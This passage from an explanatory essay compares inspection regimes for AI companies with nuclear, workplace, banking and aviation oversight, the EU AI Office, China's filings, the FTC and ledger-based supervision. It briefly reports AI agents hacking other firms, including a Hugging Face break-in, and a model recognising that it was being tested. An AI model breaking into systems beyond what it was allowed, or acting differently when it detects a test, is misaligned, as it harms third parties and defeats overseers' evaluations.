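### Powers that only a law can give

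*Article 75a*, recently added to the EU AI Act, gives such powers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. The powers apply to AI systems the office oversees, such as a chatbot whose developer also built the underlying model. Officials may enter the company's premises in the EU, examine and copy its records, ask staff for explanations and record the answers, and seal rooms or files during the inspection. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive.

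Like the threat of losing accreditation, a fine can deter a company without tying up its money. The maximum fine for breaking the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

### A resident inspector at a nuclear plant

The United States has stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) usually keeps two at each site and moves them after at most seven years, so that they don't grow too close to the staff. The operator must give them a free office and the same access as its regular employees, and must not warn anyone that an inspector has arrived.

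Suppose an inspector watches a routine test of a diesel generator that would power the cooling pumps in a blackout, and the generator fails to start.

1. She reads the maintenance records, questions the mechanics and learns that somebody fitted a fuel valve wrongly six weeks ago.
2. The operator has to repair the generator by a deadline set in its licence, typically three to 14 days, or shut down the reactor.
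3. NRC analysts estimate how much risk the fault added. Suppose the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core is 1 in 100,000 with the generator and 5 in 100,000 without it. Over 42 days, the fault added 4 in 100,000 × 42/365, or about 4.6 in a million.
4. The NRC gives the finding a colour. Green means an added risk below 1 in a million, white means 1 to 10 in a million, and yellow and red are worse. This finding is white, so the plant gets extra inspections.
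5. The operator can dispute the rating with its own evidence. The NRC publishes the result.

An AI inspector with the same access could carry out the first step today. The third step has no good equivalent in AI inspection. An inspector of the hiring model could estimate how many women it wrongly rejected, but nobody has an accepted way to calculate how much a gap in a developer's monitoring adds to the risk of losing control of an AI system. Without such a method, inspectors and companies will argue about which findings are serious.

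Inspectors who work on site can still miss things. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten about 15 centimetres into the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a lining less than a centimetre thick. The damage had developed over years while NRC inspectors were at the plant.

### Random inspections in California

Measuring whether inspections work is hard because inspectors tend to visit the places that worry them most. A factory that had ten injuries in an unusually bad year might have only six the next year even if nobody inspected it. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that ordinary comparisons between inspected and uninspected workplaces can therefore be highly inaccurate.

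California's workplace safety agency chooses some of its inspections at random, which avoids this problem. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

Levine (2012) told a committee of the US Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs than the control group. These figures imply that the average cost per injury was about 19% lower (0.74 / 0.91 = 0.81). The inspections may have prevented a larger share of serious injuries than of minor ones, but this is less certain than the fall in injuries because a few very expensive cases can dominate the costs. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales or the firms' survival.

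More inspections don't always help. In a later trial in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues had the state regulator roughly double its inspections of randomly chosen plants, but average pollution hardly changed. The regulator was already using its own judgement to find the worst polluters, and the extra visits mostly turned up smaller violations that it did not punish.

The California researchers could also count injuries from insurance claims. Women whom a hiring model wrongly rejects rarely know it, so they file few claims. A regulator would therefore have to measure shortlist rates itself to tell whether its inspections worked. It could then copy the California design by choosing half of the vendors at random for early inspections and comparing the two groups' shortlist rates a year later.

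### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and the bank failed the next day. The failure was then the second-largest of any bank in US history.

The bank's supervisors at the US central bank could read its confidential records and order it to change. The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded from its own review that the supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was as it grew, and had done too little to get the problems they found fixed. When the bank collapsed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors were preparing to downgrade its rating for interest-rate risk, but the bank failed before they finished.

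KQED (2023) reports that the review also found a political cause, blaming rule changes in 2019, which exempted all but the biggest banks from strict scrutiny, and a cultural shift towards less assertive supervision. Michael Barr, who led the review, had some interest in this explanation, because the changes came from his predecessor and he had been the Federal Reserve's head of supervision for eight months when the bank failed. Still, the review also harshly criticised the supervisors who worked under him.

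A decentralised network might have spotted the danger, since the bank's published accounts for 2022 showed about $15 billion of unrecognised losses on bonds, against equity of about $16 billion. But the network could not have ordered the bank to raise capital or sell the bonds. A public warning might also have started the run earlier.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner before it can carry passengers in the United States. Under a programme that Congress required, manufacturers' own employees do part of this work on the FAA's behalf. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down.

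JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists five causes that congressional investigators found: production pressure, faulty assumptions about design and performance, a culture of concealment, conflicts of interest among the FAA's representatives at Boeing, and Boeing's influence over its regulator. In 2012, for example, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the plane's flight-control software activated by mistake, a delay that would have been catastrophic in flight. Boeing employees with FAA duties knew of the result but did not report it to the agency.

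The FAA therefore relied on the firm for information, and the firm withheld it. The investigators also found regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. According to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, they accused FAA managers of siding with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts. The investigators worked for the committee's Democratic majority, which was seeking tighter rules, but the FAA's conduct after the first crash supports their criticism. An internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and a second one crashed three months later.

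The aircraft had also met the formal requirements. Good Morning America quoted the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, as saying, "The problem is it was compliant and not safe." A vendor that holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate but sells a discriminatory hiring model is in a similar position.

### Who can inspect AI companies

Most countries don't have an inspectorate for AI with powers like the NRC's. The main public bodies differ greatly in what they can demand:

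| Body | Access | Power to stop a model | Published figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Compulsory | Yes | 145 staff |
| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement with developers | No | £66 million a year |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | By agreement with developers | No | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024 |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Compulsory filing of public services | Yes | 302 generative AI services filed by the end of 2024 |
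| US Federal Trade Commission | Compulsory documents and testimony | Only after legal proceedings | $426 million for all its work in fiscal 2024 |

The British government set up its institute in 2023 without legal powers to enter a company or demand a model. The US centre began the same year as the AI Safety Institute, and in August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let it test their models before and after release. Voluntary access can produce good research, such as the British institute's finding that a model recognised its tests. But an institute that depends on developers' consent has a reason not to upset them, just as a private auditor does.

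### The EU AI Office

The AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and require changes. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can also evaluate a model to investigate Europe-wide risks, or when a company's documents don't settle whether it complies.

The detailed rules give officials more access than any private auditor has negotiated. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials request a model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. Officials can also require the developer to switch off logging that would show what they looked at. The Commission can appoint outside experts, after considering any contracts the experts had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object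 that an expert isn't independent, but it can't veto the appointment the way OpenAI can veto Transluce's staff. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

The office has started to use its powers. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A month later, Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) cited a Euronews report that the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other firms.

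Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers those incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* article that places the Hugging Face break-in in a legal grey area, because the Act generally exempts tests done before a model's release. The office appears to have depended on the company for news of the break-in. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post.

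Geography limits inspections too. Officials can enter premises only in the EU, while OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco. Officials with remote access could still test a model, but they could not ask its engineers about the results in person. According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the leading developers. Putting teams inside American companies would probably require the companies' consent or an agreement with the US government.

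Even with full access, officials need a standard to judge by. Martino Lena points out that the office still depends partly on developers' own criteria for what "safe" means and when they have tested enough. This resembles the FAA's reliance on Boeing's assumptions. She proposes a public classification of these choices, so that developers would have to disclose them and outsiders could compare them.

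### Whether the office has enough people

The EU AI Office has 34 people in its compliance team and 38 in its safety team, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has asked for 38 more posts in the 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

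METR's assessment at Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks. A safety team of 38 people, each working 44 weeks a year, has 1,672 person-weeks. If it spent a quarter of that time on similar assessments, it could do roughly 15 a year. This would cover the leading developers, but each would be examined on only one question, and the answer might be out of date within months.

Inspectors' skill may therefore matter more than their number, as it did at Silicon Valley Bank. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. But few people can investigate a leading model well, and AI companies can usually pay them far more than a government can. A decentralised network would have to recruit from the same small group. An inspectorate can at least hire outside experts for a single case, as the Commission's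 rules allow.

### National authorities and the hiring model

The AI Office would probably not inspect the hiring vendor. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* notes that the office's exclusive remit leaves out certain high-risk uses, and a vendor that builds on another company's model falls outside that remit anyway. Inspection is instead the job of a national market surveillance authority, the kind of body that removes unsafe toys and appliances from sale. Once the rules for hiring systems apply in December 2027, the authority will be able to examine the vendor's training and test data and order the vendor to fix or withdraw the model.

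Many member states are not ready to carry out inspections. They had until August 2025 to name the authorities responsible for the Act. By 17 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, nine of the 27 had designated both of the authorities the Act requires, 12 had partly done so or had plans to, and six had named none. Inspection can't protect applicants in a country that has no authority to carry it out.

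### China's filing system

China checks many AI services before the public can use them. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI that could influence public opinion have had to assess its security and file it with the Cyberspace Administration. Under a technical standard from 2024, they are expected to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. The model is tested on a sample of at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable, so it can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass.

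The risks include sex discrimination and incitement to subvert the state or undermine national unity. Officials can therefore use the same power to block a chatbot that discriminates or one that criticises the government. The filing rules don't cover tools that companies use only internally, so they probably wouldn't apply to an employer's private hiring model.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

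The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the agency confirmed the subpoenas in mid-October, as part of an inquiry it began in the summer. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the demands to each company run to 50 pages and cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Such testimony is under oath, so a witness who knowingly lies risks prosecution, which was not a risk in METR's interviews at Anthropic.

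The FTC has narrower legal powers than an inspectorate. It can pursue unfair or deceptive practices, for example if the hiring vendor advertised its model as free of bias while its own tests showed otherwise. It can't require a company to get approval before releasing a model. It usually can't fine a company for a first offence under its general ban on such practices, but it can order the company to change and seek penalties if the company disobeys. If a company refuses to hand over documents, the FTC has to ask a court to compel it.

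### Governments that misuse or neglect oversight

A government with these powers might use them for political reasons, inspecting companies it dislikes and sparing its friends. Anthropic warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thinks the FTC's demands appear to support this. The evidence is mixed, because the FTC also subpoenaed OpenAI and has demanded testimony from people at other AI companies.

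Governments may also choose not to enforce their rules. According to Uuk's newsletter, fears about competitiveness and shortages of staff and money have slowed enforcement of the EU's AI Act. Foreign pressure can also slow enforcement. Soares reports that after the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay a "very big price".

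A network outside any state's control would help most when officials want to hide a finding. Auditors in several countries could test a public chatbot and post the results on a blockchain that no government could edit. They could also examine products that regulators ignore. University researchers and journalists already do this without a blockchain, but they are easier to sue or censor.

The network would be much less useful for anything that requires a company's cooperation. It couldn't compel a developer to hand over internal logs, and a government could order the developer not to. Its auditors would still live under some country's laws, and a hostile government could prosecute those it identified. The network could also be biased towards one of the companies if large token holders had invested in it.

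Courts offer protection against misuse that a token vote doesn't. Under Article 75a, a company can challenge the AI Office's decisions before the EU's highest court, and officials may use the information they collect only to apply the Act. Courts have more difficulty remedying neglect, since they rarely order a regulator to inspect a particular company. Having several independent authorities would make it less likely that all of them neglect inspections at the same time. Finland and Norway are leading a proposal for an international body to monitor AI safety, and Uuk reports that 20 other countries have signed it. Such a body might be less exposed to pressure from any one government, but it would need members to grant it access, and the US government has resisted international rules.

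### Reading compliance from a shared ledger

Regulators could also use a blockchain themselves. *Embedded supervision* (Auer, 2019), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, proposes that supervisors check financial firms' compliance by reading a market's ledger directly. Suppose a bank must hold capital worth at least 8% of its loans, and both exist as tokens on a ledger. The bank has $8.5 million of capital and $100 million of loans. When a borrower defaults on $1 million, capital falls to $7.5 million and loans to $99 million, so capital is now about 7.6% of loans. The supervisor's software would detect the breach at once, so the supervisor would not have to wait for the bank's next report.

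This is worthwhile only if the ledger is reliable. In Auer's model, the supervisor can trust a record when the parties who maintain the ledger would lose more by rewriting it than they could gain. He also expects the system to need an effective legal framework, so that a token gives its holder an actual claim on the loan. Ledger Insights notes that the proposal assumes permissioned blockchains. The proposal is thus a tool for a public authority to use rather than a replacement for one.

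Trials of embedded supervision have been small. In 2022 the European Commission offered €250,000 for a project to build and test it on Ethereum. The Bank for International Settlements later worked with the Bank of England to build Pyxtrial, a prototype for monitoring stablecoins, which are tokens whose issuers promise to keep their value steady, usually by holding reserves of ordinary assets. Software can count the tokens on public blockchains, but the reserves are in banks and bond accounts, so the prototype needs data from outside the blockchain to check them. Proof of reserves for exchanges has a similar gap, because an exchange's assets are on a blockchain but its debts are not.

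A regulator could supervise the hiring model in a similar way. The vendor's software would log every score, and the regulator's software would calculate shortlist rates each day and raise an alarm when women's rate fell below an agreed share of men's. A witnessed transparency log would be enough for this. The regulator would find a new gap within days rather than at the next annual audit. It would still have to send inspectors to compare the log with the employer's own list of applicants.
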